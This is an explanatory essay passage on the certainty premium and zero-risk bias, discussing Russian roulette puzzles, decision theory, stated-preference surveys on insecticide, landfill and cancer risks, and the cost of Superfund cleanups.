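Changing the outcomes means treating "alive" as more than one state. Someone who has survived a four-bullet gun may feel a relief that someone who faced an empty one does not. If each kind of survival has its own utility, the equations above no longer share a common term, and x can exceed y without contradiction. This preserves expected utility, but relief must have peculiar effects to produce the common answers. Relief reduces what a victim would pay to empty a two-bullet gun, because it makes surviving that gun more valuable. For the victim to pay more to remove both of two bullets than one of four, going from three bullets to four must therefore raise the value of survival by a larger proportion than going from none to two. For them to pay more for the only bullet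 than for one of four, going from three to four must raise that value by more than a quarter, even if surviving a one-bullet gun brings no relief. Few people would say that their lives would be worth a quarter more because the gun they survived had held four bullets instead of three.

Utilities that depend on more than the final result can also lead to bad choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, examine a rule based on the medical principle "first, do no harm", under which killing a patient counts twice as much as saving one. A player is due to use a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two guns are independent, the player has a 6/42 chance of surviving only with the safer gun and a 5/42 chance of surviving only with the original. If a rescue adds half a point and a killing subtracts one, switching scores 3/42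 − 5/42, or −1/21, and the rule leads to the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this by comparing each gun's overall chance of survival before applying the rule, which then favours switching.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend such rules against the charge of incoherence. They prove that a person who cares about what would have happened can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if each outcome includes the results of the options not taken. The same preferences may break the conditions when only the actual results count. They also apply the numbers to a judge who thinks it worse to cause a rearrest by imposing cash bail than to fail to prevent one, a case in which the rule seems reasonable. Their proof shows that such a preference can be consistent, but not that it is wise. Describing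 outcomes in enough detail makes a great many choices consistent, including paying more to remove the only bullet, so the added detail needs its own justification.

The alternative is to change the theory. The decision weights that explained Allais's choices predict both common answers. If the victim has $100,000 and weights the chance of survival by Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains, they would pay about $36,000 to remove one of four bullets, $59,000 to remove the only bullet and $74,000 to remove both of two bullets. The formula may describe what people do, but it doesn't justify their choices.

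Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) argue in *How Valuable are Chances?* that it can be rational to pay extra for the step that makes survival certain, because a person may value being safe as well as surviving. In their account, expected utility depends on Chance Neutrality, the idea that once something has happened, it should not matter how likely it was beforehand. Combined with the principle that people's confidence should match the known chances, Chance Neutrality entails that an option's value rises in a straight line with probability. They accept the principle about confidence but deny that rationality requires the straight line, so they also reject Chance Neutrality as a requirement.

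The usual objection is that such a person can be led into a sure loss. Suppose someone with no heirs would pay up to $74,000 to empty a gun with two bullets but only $36,000 to remove one of four, and the price is $50,000. Before the coin toss in Landsburg's story, they do not want to buy, so they would pay a dollar to lock their wallet. If they survive the toss, they face a one-in-three risk that they can remove entirely. Now they want to buy, so they pay another dollar to unlock the wallet and then pay the $50,000. They have spent two dollars more than a person who waited and bought the same thing.

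Defenders can answer that two dollars is a small price for escaping a conclusion they find absurd, or that a sensible person would make a plan before the toss and keep to it. The second answer avoids the loss but abandons part of the common answer, because someone who keeps to the plan must refuse to empty the gun for $50,000 after surviving the toss, although they would gladly pay that price if there had been no toss. The objection does not prove that valuing safety for its own sake is irrational, but it does show that people with this preference lose more money as they make more decisions in stages.

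The captors in Zeckhauser's problem demand only one round. Some defenders point out that a person who plays repeatedly survives indefinitely only if the gun is empty, which is true but applies to recurring risks.

Ordinary concern for heirs is the strongest defence of paying more to remove both bullets of two, because it needs no unusual theory and applies to most people. It doesn't justify paying more to remove the only bullet unless money would be worth more after death than in life. Otherwise, expected utility doesn't support the certainty premium in that comparison, and anyone who defends it must hold that being safe has a value beyond the lives saved.

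### Whether people pay more when the baseline risk is higher

Most people never face a risk near one in six, and the theory's predictions about baseline risk are hard to test at ordinary levels of risk. The high-payment effect, by which each payment leaves a buyer poorer, works against the dead-anyway effect. Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a population of 100 in which one person, on average, will die. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk, people's total payment would be highest when one person bears the whole risk. If it removes a quarter, the total would be highest when all 100 share the risk equally, because one person bearing it alone could not afford as much as the group.

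In 1987 V. Kerry Smith and William Desvousges used a survey about hazardous waste to test whether people would pay more when their baseline risk was higher, and rejected the hypothesis. Kip Viscusi and William Evans found support for it in 1990. Horowitz and Carson suspected that the risk figures were part of the problem, because official statistics may not match what people believe and respondents may not accept the figures a survey gives them.

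They therefore asked members of two parent-teacher associations to rank eight hazards, such as radon, car exhaust and pesticide residues on food, by where they would want the government to spend $50 million a year. The members also ranked the hazards by current deaths, by likely deaths in 20 years and by the danger to themselves. The two surveys produced 68 and 104 complete responses. In both, people wanted to spend the money on the hazards they thought more dangerous. Expected future deaths had the strongest influence, followed by personal danger and then current deaths, which had no statistically significant effect in the second survey.

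Horowitz and Carson asked respondents to rank the hazards by how many deaths the government could prevent for the same effort. Respondents preferred to reduce higher baseline risks even after allowing for this ranking and for concern about plants and wildlife, both of which also influenced their priorities. The number of people exposed made no significant difference.

The result is evidence against a general preference for eliminating small risks, since respondents could have given priority to hazards that were nearly gone. It is poor evidence for the dead-anyway effect, though. Respondents were spending public money, which they would not have missed if they died, and the hazards were far too small for the effect to matter much even if they had been spending their own. They also had no option to reduce a risk to zero. Horowitz and Carson concluded that the value of preventing a death might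 be higher where the baseline risk is higher, which would cast doubt on the goal of spending the same amount per life saved on every hazard. But the rankings contain no prices, so they cannot show how much higher the value would be.

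## What shoppers would pay for a harmless insecticide

Unlike Horowitz and Carson, Viscusi and colleagues asked people in their 1987 survey for prices, including a price for reducing a risk to zero. Interviewers from a marketing firm recruited 1,519 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. The 785 who used outdoor insect sprays answered questions about an insecticide, and the other 734 answered the same questions about a toilet bowl cleaner.

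Each shopper examined a made-up product with a professionally printed label. The interviewer then explained that misuse could cause two kinds of injury. For the insecticide, these were inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning. For the toilet cleaner, they were eye burns and poisoning by chloramine, a gas that forms when the cleaner is mixed with bleach. Parents of children under five heard about child poisoning instead of skin poisoning or eye burns. The insecticide cost $10 a bottle and the cleaner $2, and each product caused 15 injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles.

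The interviewer asked how much more the shopper would pay per bottle for a safer version that worked equally well. One version eliminated the first kind of injury, another the second, and a third both. Two more versions caused 5 fewer injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles, then 10 fewer. Last, the interviewer offered a discount on a version that caused one more injury of each kind. Interviewers wanted to know what shoppers would pay for their own safety alone, so they corrected anyone who assumed that other households would have fewer injuries too, and asked again.

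### The price of the last step

Insecticide buyers without young children said they would pay, on average, an extra $1.04 for 5 fewer injuries of each kind, $1.37 for 10 fewer and $3.78 to eliminate them. Subtracting each amount from the next gives how much more they would pay for each further reduction.

| Fall in both risks, per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
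|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| 5 to zero | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

Each step prevents the same number of injuries, but the step to zero accounted for 64 per cent of the total that insecticide buyers without young children would pay, and 71 per cent for those with young children. For the toilet cleaner, the shares were 50 and 45 per cent. These results were not due to a few very high answers, since 59 to 75 per cent of shoppers in each of the four groups valued the step from 5 to zero more than the step from 10 to 5, and at most 11 per cent valued it less.

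Viscusi and colleagues took the fall in price from the first step to the second as support for expected utility, because each purchase leaves a buyer with less money. That would lower the price, but by far less than this, since spending $1.04 on insecticide doesn't make anyone poor enough to value the next equal cut two thirds less. In *Reference Dependence Value of Risk*, a later survey of 4,745 households about environmental health risks, the estimated effect of income on such prices was less than a penny. More likely, the shoppers hardly distinguished between the two partial cuts, and had one price in mind for a safer product and a much higher one for a harmless product.

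A very low price for the second step makes the certainty premium look larger. Comparing the last step with the first avoids the problem. On that measure, the premium is large for insecticide, where buyers without young children valued the last step at 2.3 times the first and those with young children at 3.1 times. It is small or absent for toilet cleaner, where buyers without young children valued the last step at 1.3 times the first and those with young children valued the two steps equally.

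### Zero-risk bias in the same answers

The survey can also test whether people would give up some overall safety to bring one risk to zero. Eliminating one type of injury prevents 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles, while cutting each of the two types by 10 prevents 20.

| Group | Eliminate one injury | Eliminate the other | Cut both by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | Inhalation: $2.05 | Skin poisoning: $1.85 | $1.37 |
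| Insecticide, young children | Inhalation: $2.69 | Child poisoning: $4.29 | $2.38 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | Gas: $0.91 | Eye burns: $0.91 | $0.84 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | Gas: $0.92 | Child poisoning: $1.52 | $1.23 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, shoppers offered more for the version that would prevent fewer injuries. Judging by the paper's standard errors, only three of these gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce: both gaps for insecticide buyers without young children, and the one for child poisoning from insecticide.

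A shopper could sensibly pay more to eliminate one injury than to reduce both if that injury was much worse than the other. But 15 fewer inhalation poisonings are worth more than 10 fewer of each kind only if an inhalation poisoning is more than twice as bad as a skin poisoning, and the reverse must hold for 15 fewer skin poisonings to be worth more. Both can't be true, yet insecticide buyers without young children offered more for each elimination than for 10 fewer of each kind. Parents might have had a better reason to pay more to eliminate child poisoning, since it is plainly worse than inhalation poisoning. However, the prices they offered to eliminate each injury implied that child poisoning was only about 1.6 times as bad, when it would have to be more than twice as bad.

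Survey respondents did not choose directly between two safer insecticides, so these answers are indirect evidence of zero-risk bias. They imply that, at the same price, the average insecticide buyer without young children would pick the version that resulted in more injuries.

### Overestimating every risk except zero

Viscusi and colleagues suggested three reasons why shoppers would pay a premium to eliminate a risk. Eliminating it also ends the worry about it and the effort of thinking about it. Decision weights are steepest near zero, which would make the final reduction to zero feel larger than other reductions of the same size. Finally, people may overestimate small risks but judge zero risk correctly.

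To test the explanation from worry, Viscusi and colleagues compared what shoppers would pay to eliminate both injuries at once with the sum of what they would pay to eliminate each one. If shoppers can stop thinking about safety only when both risks are gone, a completely safe bottle should be worth more than that sum. Insecticide buyers without young children offered $3.78 for the safe bottle and $3.90 for the two separate eliminations combined, and no group showed a statistically significant difference. The researchers concluded that the cause was something about each particular risk, such as overestimation. The test is weak for parents buying insecticide, who offered $1.11 more for the safe bottle than for the two eliminations combined, with a standard error of $1.27. It also can't distinguish overestimation from decision weights, which would apply to each risk separately too.

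Even a shopper who obeys expected utility can pay a premium for zero risk if they overestimate the risk that remains after smaller reductions. Suppose a shopper accepts that the current spray causes 15 poisonings per 10,000 bottles but only half believes a claim that a new formula causes fewer. Told that the figure is now 10, the shopper believes 12.5. Told that it is 5, the shopper believes 10. But the shopper fully believes a promise to eliminate "all chance" of poisoning, because it gives no figure to adjust. The shopper therefore sees the three steps as falls of 2.5, 2.5 and 10, and should pay four times as much for the last as for each of the others. In the survey, insecticide buyers without young children paid 3.5 times as much for the last step as for the average of the first two, and parents paid 4.8 times as much.

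There is independent evidence that people judge risks in roughly this way. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate rare causes of death. Viscusi later reanalysed their data and argued that this need not be a bias. Someone who starts from a general idea of how dangerous things are, and learns only part of the truth about each hazard, will move towards the correct figure without reaching it, and so will overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones.

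The explanation's weak point is its assumption that shoppers doubt a 5 but accept a zero. A shopper who also only half believed the zero would put the remaining risk at 7.5, see three equal falls of 2.5, and offer no premium for reaching zero. If anything, the zero deserves the most doubt, since no manufacturer can be certain that nobody will ever misuse a poison. The explanation fits the prices, but Viscusi and colleagues report no measure of shoppers' beliefs to check it against.

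Later work shows that the prices people say they would pay can be a poor guide to the size of small risks. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020), in *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, asked about plastic bottles containing bisphenol A, residues of the weedkiller atrazine and traces of prescription drugs in water. People offered very large amounts to reduce these risks even when they were unsure whether they were exposed, and the researchers doubted that the amounts measured real benefits. People who offer this much could be overestimating the risk or ignoring its probability altogether.

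If overestimation is the cause, the premium results from a factual mistake. The shopper in the example pays for a fall of 10 and gets a fall of 5. Clearer information would then shrink the premium, and an agency would do better to use the true figures than to rely on the shopper's prices.

### Refusing one more injury in 10,000

In the last question, the risk of each injury rose from 15 to 16 per 10,000 bottles. Between 62 and 77 per cent of shoppers in the four groups said they would not buy the product at any discount. Overestimation does not explain this response. In a trial run, almost everyone had refused a rise of 5 per 10,000. If a shopper thought even a free bottle was too risky, the interviewer asked how much the maker would have to pay them to use it.

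Those who did name a price wanted average discounts of $1.28 to $5.52 a bottle. The largest was for the toilet cleaner, which cost only $2. The discounts were about 6 to 42 times as large as what the same groups would pay per injury to cut both risks by 5. A shopper who half believed the stated figures would see a rise from 15 to 16 as a rise of 0.5, which should make it easier to accept.

Viscusi and colleagues called this a reference risk effect, meaning that people judge a change in risk by whether it moves up or down from the level they are used to. Some of the people who refused probably also objected to a maker who would sell a more dangerous product. *Reference Dependence Value of Risk* (2012) instead attributed the gap between what people demand to accept a risk and what they will pay to avoid it largely to their reactions to changes in cost.

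These refusals matter for the certainty premium because the same people gave both sets of answers. Most of them already used products of this kind, with the risks the interviewer described, yet would not accept one more injury per 10,000 bottles for any amount of money. They evidently did not trade money against probability at a steady rate in either direction, so the amount they would pay to eliminate the risk may also reflect a simple rule, such as always preferring the safe product.

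### How far to trust the prices

The Greensboro shoppers didn't actually pay anything, so their dollar figures are probably too high. In *Using respondent uncertainty to mitigate hypothetical bias in a stated choice experiment*, people's hypothetical choices implied that they would pay three times as much for a public good as their choices with real payments did. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* describes a field test that asked the same people both kinds of question. Everyone who said no to a hypothetical purchase also refused the real one, but some who had said yes then declined to buy. If people exaggerated every answer in the same proportion, insecticide buyers would still value the last reduction in risk at more than twice the first. But people may find it especially easy to say they would pay for a completely safe product when no money changes hands.

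Shoppers' valuations also depend on how the question is asked. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988), in *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation*, interviewed 368 other Greensboro shoppers about bleach and drain opener. Each shopper named the highest price they would pay, as in the insecticide survey, and also compared pairs of products with different prices and risks. About half named a price first, and Magat and colleagues compared the two methods using the answers each shopper gave first. The comparisons gave higher values for all four injuries. For hand burns from drain opener, naming a price gave about 6 cents for each injury avoided in two million homes, and the comparisons gave at least 55 cents.

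Viscusi and colleagues list the six insecticide survey questions in one order, with the three eliminations first, and don't mention varying it. Shoppers who had just said what they would pay for a harmless insecticide then had to price one that would still poison people. That contrast may have made the partial reductions seem less valuable, which could explain some of the premium for eliminating risk.

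All the shoppers also started from the same risk, because Viscusi and colleagues feared that changing it would make the scenario less believable. The step to zero was therefore always the third step, the last 5 in 10,000 and part of the largest reduction, so the survey can't show whether the premium would be larger or smaller if zero were further away. Later researchers have varied such figures at random. In *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, parents considered vaccines that would cut their own risk of heart disease by either 10 or 70 per cent and their child's by either 20 or 80 per cent, but none of the vaccines eliminated the risk, so that design could not detect a certainty premium.

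### Later surveys

In *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium* (2014), Viscusi, Huber and Bell surveyed a large, nationally representative American sample about cancer risks and found that people placed a higher value on policies that reduced the risk to zero. In *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life* (2016), Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues put the American premium at 14 per cent and looked for one in Sweden by surveying 500 people aged 50 to 74 about five causes of death.

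About half of the Swedes said how much they would pay to cut their ten-year risk of dying from each cause by 10 per 100,000, starting from the actual risk for their age and sex. They then imagined that every risk had already fallen to 10 per 100,000 and said how much they would pay to eliminate the rest. The others answered the same questions with cuts of 5. Both cuts would prevent the same number of deaths, so any extra they would pay for the second is a premium for reaching zero.

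| Cause of death | Premium for removing the last 10 per 100,000 | Premium for removing the last 5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 21% | 15% |
| Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells | 40% | 19% |
| ALS, a fatal paralysing disease | 19% | 17% |
| Road accident | 36% | 19%, not significant |
| Sudden cardiac arrest | 21% | 7%, not significant |

Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues (2019) reported in *Risk Analysis* that people would pay around 20 per cent more overall for a risk reduction that removed all of the remaining risk. This premium is far below the insecticide figures but close to the toilet cleaner's, if the last step is again compared with the first. It would have been much larger if people had been comparing percentages. Men aged 65 to 69, for example, had a ten-year risk of sudden cardiac arrest of 4,254 per 100,000, so a cut of 10 per 100,000 removed only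 about 0.2 per cent of it.

The clearest null results in these surveys are the missing premiums for road accidents and cardiac arrest at the lower risk. Olofsson and colleagues suggest that dread sustains the premium for cancer and ALS when little risk remains. The missing premiums could also be due to chance, because only 244 people saw the smaller cuts and their answers varied widely. The Swedes were also not very sensitive to the size of the cuts. When asked for one price for all five, those offered cuts twice as large would pay only about a quarter more.

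Janssen, a drug company, funded the study. Every respondent priced elimination last, after seeing the total of their earlier answers, and some may have felt that eliminating what remained ought to cost more. The insecticide survey used the opposite order, so the earlier questions about elimination could have lowered the prices for partial cuts. Either order could inflate the premium for elimination. Asking the questions in random order would show how much of the premium remains.

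Many surveys can't find a premium for eliminating a risk because the researchers assume that willingness to pay is proportional to the size of the reduction. For *Heterogeneity in Values of Morbidity Risks from Drinking Water*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2012) asked 3,585 American households about stomach illness from tap water. To help people understand the risks, they showed a grid of 1,000 squares with the cases in red, and the cases a treatment prevented turned green. Someone willing to pay exactly $100 a year to cut the risk from 50 to 30 in 1,000 counted as willing to pay $250 to eliminate it. Calculated this way, the median household would pay $219 a year to remove the average risk. With an added question about elimination, a grid like this would be a good way to test whether the premium comes from overestimating small risks. If it does, the premium should shrink once people can see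 the last few red squares.

The usual way to calculate the value of a statistical life is still to divide a stated price by the change in risk, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026). This is accurate only if the price per unit of risk stays the same all the way to zero. In Greensboro, insecticide buyers without young children would pay $3.78 more per bottle to eliminate two kinds of injury, each occurring 15 times per 10,000 bottles. That works out to $2,520 for each pair of injuries avoided, but their price for avoiding only 10 of each implies $1,370 a pair. If an agency applied the higher value to a rule that prevented only 10 of each, it would count the benefits at nearly twice what these shoppers said they would pay.

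## Cleaning up one of two landfills completely

The insecticide shoppers said what they would pay for a harmless product, but they did not have to choose between eliminating one risk and preventing more injuries in total. Baron and colleagues posed that choice in a mail survey about hazardous waste. Respondents were deciding how a government should spend its money, so their own safety and money were not at stake.

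Baron and colleagues wanted the views of people with an interest in waste policy, and they posted 2,357 questionnaires to six groups.

| Group | Sent | Returned | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 1,170 | 104 | 8.9% |
| Chief executives of oil and chemical companies | 418 | 60 | 14.4% |
| Economists | 200 | 57 | 28.5% |
| Experts on hazardous waste policy | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Environmentalists | 269 | 94 | 34.9% |
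| Judges | 200 | 89 | 44.5% |

The judges were retired or semi-retired and worked as arbitrators, and legislators could have a staff member answer for them. Of the 393 people who said whether they considered themselves environmentalists, 312 said yes. Because so many questionnaires were not returned, the percentages can't be generalized to all legislators or judges, let alone the public.

### Two cities and twelve cancer cases

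The survey described two leaking landfills. One would cause 8 cases of cancer a year in a city of 2 million people, and the other would cause 4 cases a year in a city of 1 million. Money for cleanup was limited, and respondents ranked three ways of spending it. Half of them saw a version in which complete cleanup did less for the larger city.

| Option | Cases in the larger city | Cases in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
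|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean up both | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean up the smaller city's landfill (first version) | 8 to 6 | 4 to 0 | 6 |
| Completely clean up the smaller city's landfill (second version) | 8 to 7 | 4 to 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

In the first version, 18 per cent of respondents ranked complete cleanup best, fewer than the third expected if respondents had been indifferent and picked a favourite at random. Those who ranked it best gave up no safety, since all three options prevent six cases.

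In the second version, complete cleanup allows one more case of cancer a year than either alternative, so anyone who wants the fewest cases should rank it last. Forty-two per cent of respondents did not, with 11 per cent ranking it first and 31 per cent second. Baron and colleagues counted all 42 per cent as showing zero-risk bias. But people ranking the options at random would place complete cleanup first or second two-thirds of the time, so the result shows a minority tendency rather than a general rule.

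Carelessness alone doesn't explain the answers either. Careless respondents would put complete cleanup first about as often as second, but nearly three times as many respondents put it second as first. Some may have cared about both fairness and eliminating the risk in one city. Everyone in both cities starts with the same risk, 4 in a million a year, and only the first option keeps their risks equal, at 2 in a million. A respondent who ranked that option first because it was fair, and then preferred clearing one city to leaving cancers in both, would put complete cleanup second.

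Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the preference most often in both versions, and economists and experts showed it least often. Baron and colleagues had expected this because of the economists' and experts' professional training, as many of the experts had also studied economics or statistics.

The survey found that wanting polluters to clean up their own waste was a stronger motive for wasteful cleanup than wanting to reduce a risk to zero. Respondents considered two sites that would cost the same to clean up. At one, a remote site, a company had broken the rules and left waste that could harm nobody. The other, beside a growing town, held dangerous waste from a firm that had since closed. Fifty-one per cent preferred making the company clean up its own harmless waste to having the dangerous site cleaned up. In another question, 17 per cent wanted a company to clean up harmless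 waste whatever the cost, including 40 per cent of the environmentalists and 3 per cent of the experts. People who demand complete cleanup may therefore be thinking about who made the mess as much as about how much risk remains.

### Percentages in place of cases

Proportional thinking means comparing percentage reductions instead of the harm prevented. By that measure, cutting 4 cases to zero (100 per cent) is better than cutting 8 to 4 (50 per cent), so someone who attaches no special value to zero risk could still prefer complete cleanup.

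A respondent who averaged the percentage reductions in the two cities would rank complete cleanup of one landfill first in both versions, even when it prevented fewer cases. Complete cleanup averages 62.5 per cent in the first version and about 56 in the second, compared with 50 for partly cleaning up both landfills and about 44 for concentrating on the larger city. Only 18 and 11 per cent of respondents ranked complete cleanup best, so few can have relied on this method alone.

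Baron found clearer signs of proportional thinking in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (1997). People were less willing to pay for government medical insurance against a disease when more of its victims could not be cured, even though the same number could be cured. The extra incurable patients made the number of cures look smaller. In a second experiment, people decided how much of a government windfall to spend on reducing various risks. Their answers were the same whether Baron described the benefit as a percentage or as a number of lives, although they knew that some risks were much more common than others.

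Percentages don't fully explain the attraction of zero, however. In *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993) had people choose between a large cut in one risk and equal, smaller cuts in two, with the same total reduction either way. When the researchers described the options as improvements on the present situation, people preferred to cut both risks, unless one could be cut to zero. Suppose two risks both start at 10. Cutting one by 6 is a 60 per cent reduction, and cutting both by 3 is two reductions of 30 per cent. Cutting one by 10 is a 100 per cent reduction, and cutting both by 5 is two of 50. The two options' percentages add up to the same total in each comparison, so a person who relied on them would have no reason to change their preference when one risk could be cut to zero.

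When Ritov and colleagues described the same options as shortfalls from a risk-free ideal, more people were indifferent between them. Because the preference for zero risk weakened with this rewording, it is a poor guide for public budgets.

They also found that people valued eliminating one risk more highly when another risk would also fall to zero, which the insecticide shoppers had not clearly done. People valued elimination less if the source of the risk remained, as it does when a landfill is sealed under a watertight cap, even if nobody is exposed to it.

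### Changing the method

People choose the zero-risk option much more often in some tasks than in others. Schneider, Streicher and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias*, ran four studies in Germany to test whether the preference resulted from the way researchers had measured it.

In the first study, 121 students each received a piece of candy and a chance to double it or lose it. To win, a student had to draw a winning ball from each of two pots of 40. One pot held 2 losing balls and the other held 8 or 12. Before drawing, the student could remove either both losing balls from the safer pot or all but 2 from the more dangerous one. Clearing the safer pot left a 20 or 30 per cent chance of losing, while the other option left just under 10 per cent. Only 14 per cent of students cleared the safer pot.

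The same students then read about a company that might transfer them away from their family and friends. They faced a 20 or 30 per cent risk of a move to one site and a 5 per cent risk of a move to another, and could cut the larger risk to 5 per cent or the smaller one to zero. This time 47 per cent chose zero. Whether the larger risk was 20 or 30 per cent made no significant difference in either task, so the people who chose zero gave little weight to the size of the reduction they gave up.

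In the second study, 40 other students read a description of the pots and drew no balls. The share choosing zero rose to 37.5 per cent. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people think more superficially about an abstract description, or find it harder work, and so fall back on a simple rule. Raue and Schneider (2019), in *Psychological Perspectives on Perceived Safety*, also describe choosing zero as a shortcut that saves people from weighing statistics. Sixty per cent of the second group studied mathematics, science or engineering, against 19 per cent of the first, so a lack of numerical training probably does not explain the difference. But the first group also had real candy at stake, and the researchers did not measure how abstractly people thought or how much effort they made.

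People who chose zero in one task did not reliably choose it in the other. In the first study, 11 of the 17 students who cleared the safer pot also chose zero in the transfer question, compared with 46 of the other 104. In the second study, the figures were 8 of 15 and 9 of 25. Neither difference is statistically significant, although both are in the direction a stable personal preference for zero would produce. Samples of this size could miss a weak link, but a strong one looks unlikely, which makes it hard to sort people into those who have the bias and those who don't.

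The third study, of 89 students and 26 business people, varied the type of risk. Forty per cent of people chose the zero-risk option when the risk was social, 33 per cent when it was financial and 11 per cent when it concerned health. The health figure matches the 11 per cent of Baron and colleagues' respondents who ranked the worse cleanup best.

These participants also divided 10 losing balls between two pots that each held 50 winning ones, knowing that they had to draw a winning ball from each pot to win. Half split the losing balls evenly, and 31 per cent put them all in one pot. Putting them all in one pot gives a slightly better chance of winning, 83.3 per cent (50/60) compared with 82.6 per cent (50/55 squared) for an even split, although Schneider and colleagues treat it as a sign of zero-risk bias. Some participants who chose one pot explained that they wanted to be sure of at least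 one draw or to get the tension over with.

In the fourth study, 50 students imagined giving first aid to two victims of a car accident. Using all their time and bandages on one victim would reduce that person's risk of dying from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. Using them all on the other would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to zero. Only two students gave everything to the less injured person. On average, the students gave about 70 per cent of their resources to the badly injured person and 30 per cent to the other, and most mentioned fairness.

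Fairness between people weakened the preference for zero here, but it didn't lead the students to save the most lives. If each additional bandage helps a given victim equally, giving everything to the badly injured person, as six students did, removes 25 percentage points of risk and leaves both victims with a 5 per cent risk. The average 70–30 split removes about 19 points and leaves them with risks of 12.5 and 3.5 per cent. The students were apparently trying to give each victim some attention rather than make them equally safe.

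Together, the studies make it unlikely that the preference is a quirk of one questionnaire. The share of participants who showed it ranged from 4 to 47 per cent, but the studies differed in both their tasks and their participants, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

### The last few per cent at real waste sites

In 1980 the U.S. Congress passed the law known as Superfund, which created a fund to clean up abandoned waste sites and made polluters liable for the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores each site for danger and puts the most dangerous on a National Priorities List. Baron and colleagues cite an estimate of $750 billion for cleaning up the country's hazardous waste, which a change of policy could raise or lower by hundreds of billions. They suggest that zero-risk bias helps explain why the programme insisted on complete cleanups.

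Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, made the best-known case against that insistence in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a lawsuit from his own court in which a company refused to pay $9.3 million to burn soil that still held traces of chemicals at a mostly clean site in New Hampshire. Burning the soil would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of it from 70 to 245. No children played there, because the site was a swamp, and nobody seemed likely to build on it. Breyer called this the problem of "the last 10 percent," in which an agency pursues its one goal so far that the final stretch costs far more than it achieves. He also cited a former head of the EPA, who thought that workers could remove about 95 percent of the toxic material at waste sites in a few months and then spent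 years on the rest.

James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi estimated the costs and benefits of cleanup at 150 Superfund sites in *How Costly Is "Clean"?* (1999). At most of these sites, cleanup would avert less than a tenth of one expected cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case averted. Without adjusting for inflation, $100 million is about seven times the $14.2 million at which the Department of Transportation now values preventing a death. In another paper the same year, they calculated that the most effective 5 per cent of the spending would bring more than 99 per cent of the reduction in cancer.

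These figures are strong evidence of waste but weaker evidence that a pursuit of zero caused it. An agency also wastes money when it cleans up sites that threatened hardly anyone, however thorough the cleanup. Superfund doesn't require zero risk either, since the EPA generally accepts a residual lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Breyer's complaint is about the expense of getting close to zero. Proportional thinking may explain that spending better than an attraction to zero itself, because going from 95 to 99 per cent clean still sounds like doing most of the remaining job.

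The EPA also paid for research into how much cleanup people want. For *An Evaluation of Public Preferences for Superfund Site Cleanup*, Schulze, McClelland and colleagues (1994) paid 267 people in the Denver area $30 each to complete a long questionnaire. Most of them read about an imaginary waste site in a community of 80,000 households that would have to pay for the cleanup itself over ten years. They chose among five options: doing nothing, restricting use of the site, covering it with a soil cap and filtering the water, covering it and building a barrier against contaminated groundwater, or removing all the waste. The researchers told participants that both kinds of cap would leave no health risk. In some versions, removing the waste carried a small risk, because contaminated dust and lorry accidents could kill one person in 10 million a year during the work.

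| Version | Monthly cost of complete cleanup | Monthly cost of the cheaper cap | Stated health risk from complete cleanup | Ranked complete cleanup first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial site | $12 | $4 | None | 61% |
| Landfill | $25 | $4 | None | 50% |
| Landfill | $25 | $4 | Small | 41% |
| Landfill | $50 | $8 | Small | 32.5% |

Many people accepted less than complete cleanup, and more did so as the price and risk of complete cleanup rose. Each version had only 40 to 62 participants, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

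The people who chose complete cleanup are harder to explain, since their choice was not zero-risk bias in the usual sense. A household could already have zero stated risk for $4 a month, yet half the people in the second row would have paid $25. In the third row, 41 per cent chose the $25 option even though its stated risk was higher than the $4 option's. They seem to have wanted the waste gone, which fits Ritov and colleagues' finding about the source of a risk. When Schulze and colleagues asked participants in the second row to rate how well each option solved the landfill's problems, from 1 to 10, complete cleanup averaged 8.2 and the two caps 5.0 and 5.4.

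Distrust is another likely reason. Nearly 60 per cent of those who read about a landfill thought that scientists either did not know the real health risks of hazardous substances or underestimated them. One person who tested an early draft worried that a site left in place might blow up in 20 years, as landfills had done when methane built up inside them. Someone who doubts that a soil cap reduces the risk to zero, as claimed, has a reason other than bias to pay for removal. Another tester, though, asked whether removal would simply move the hazard somewhere else.

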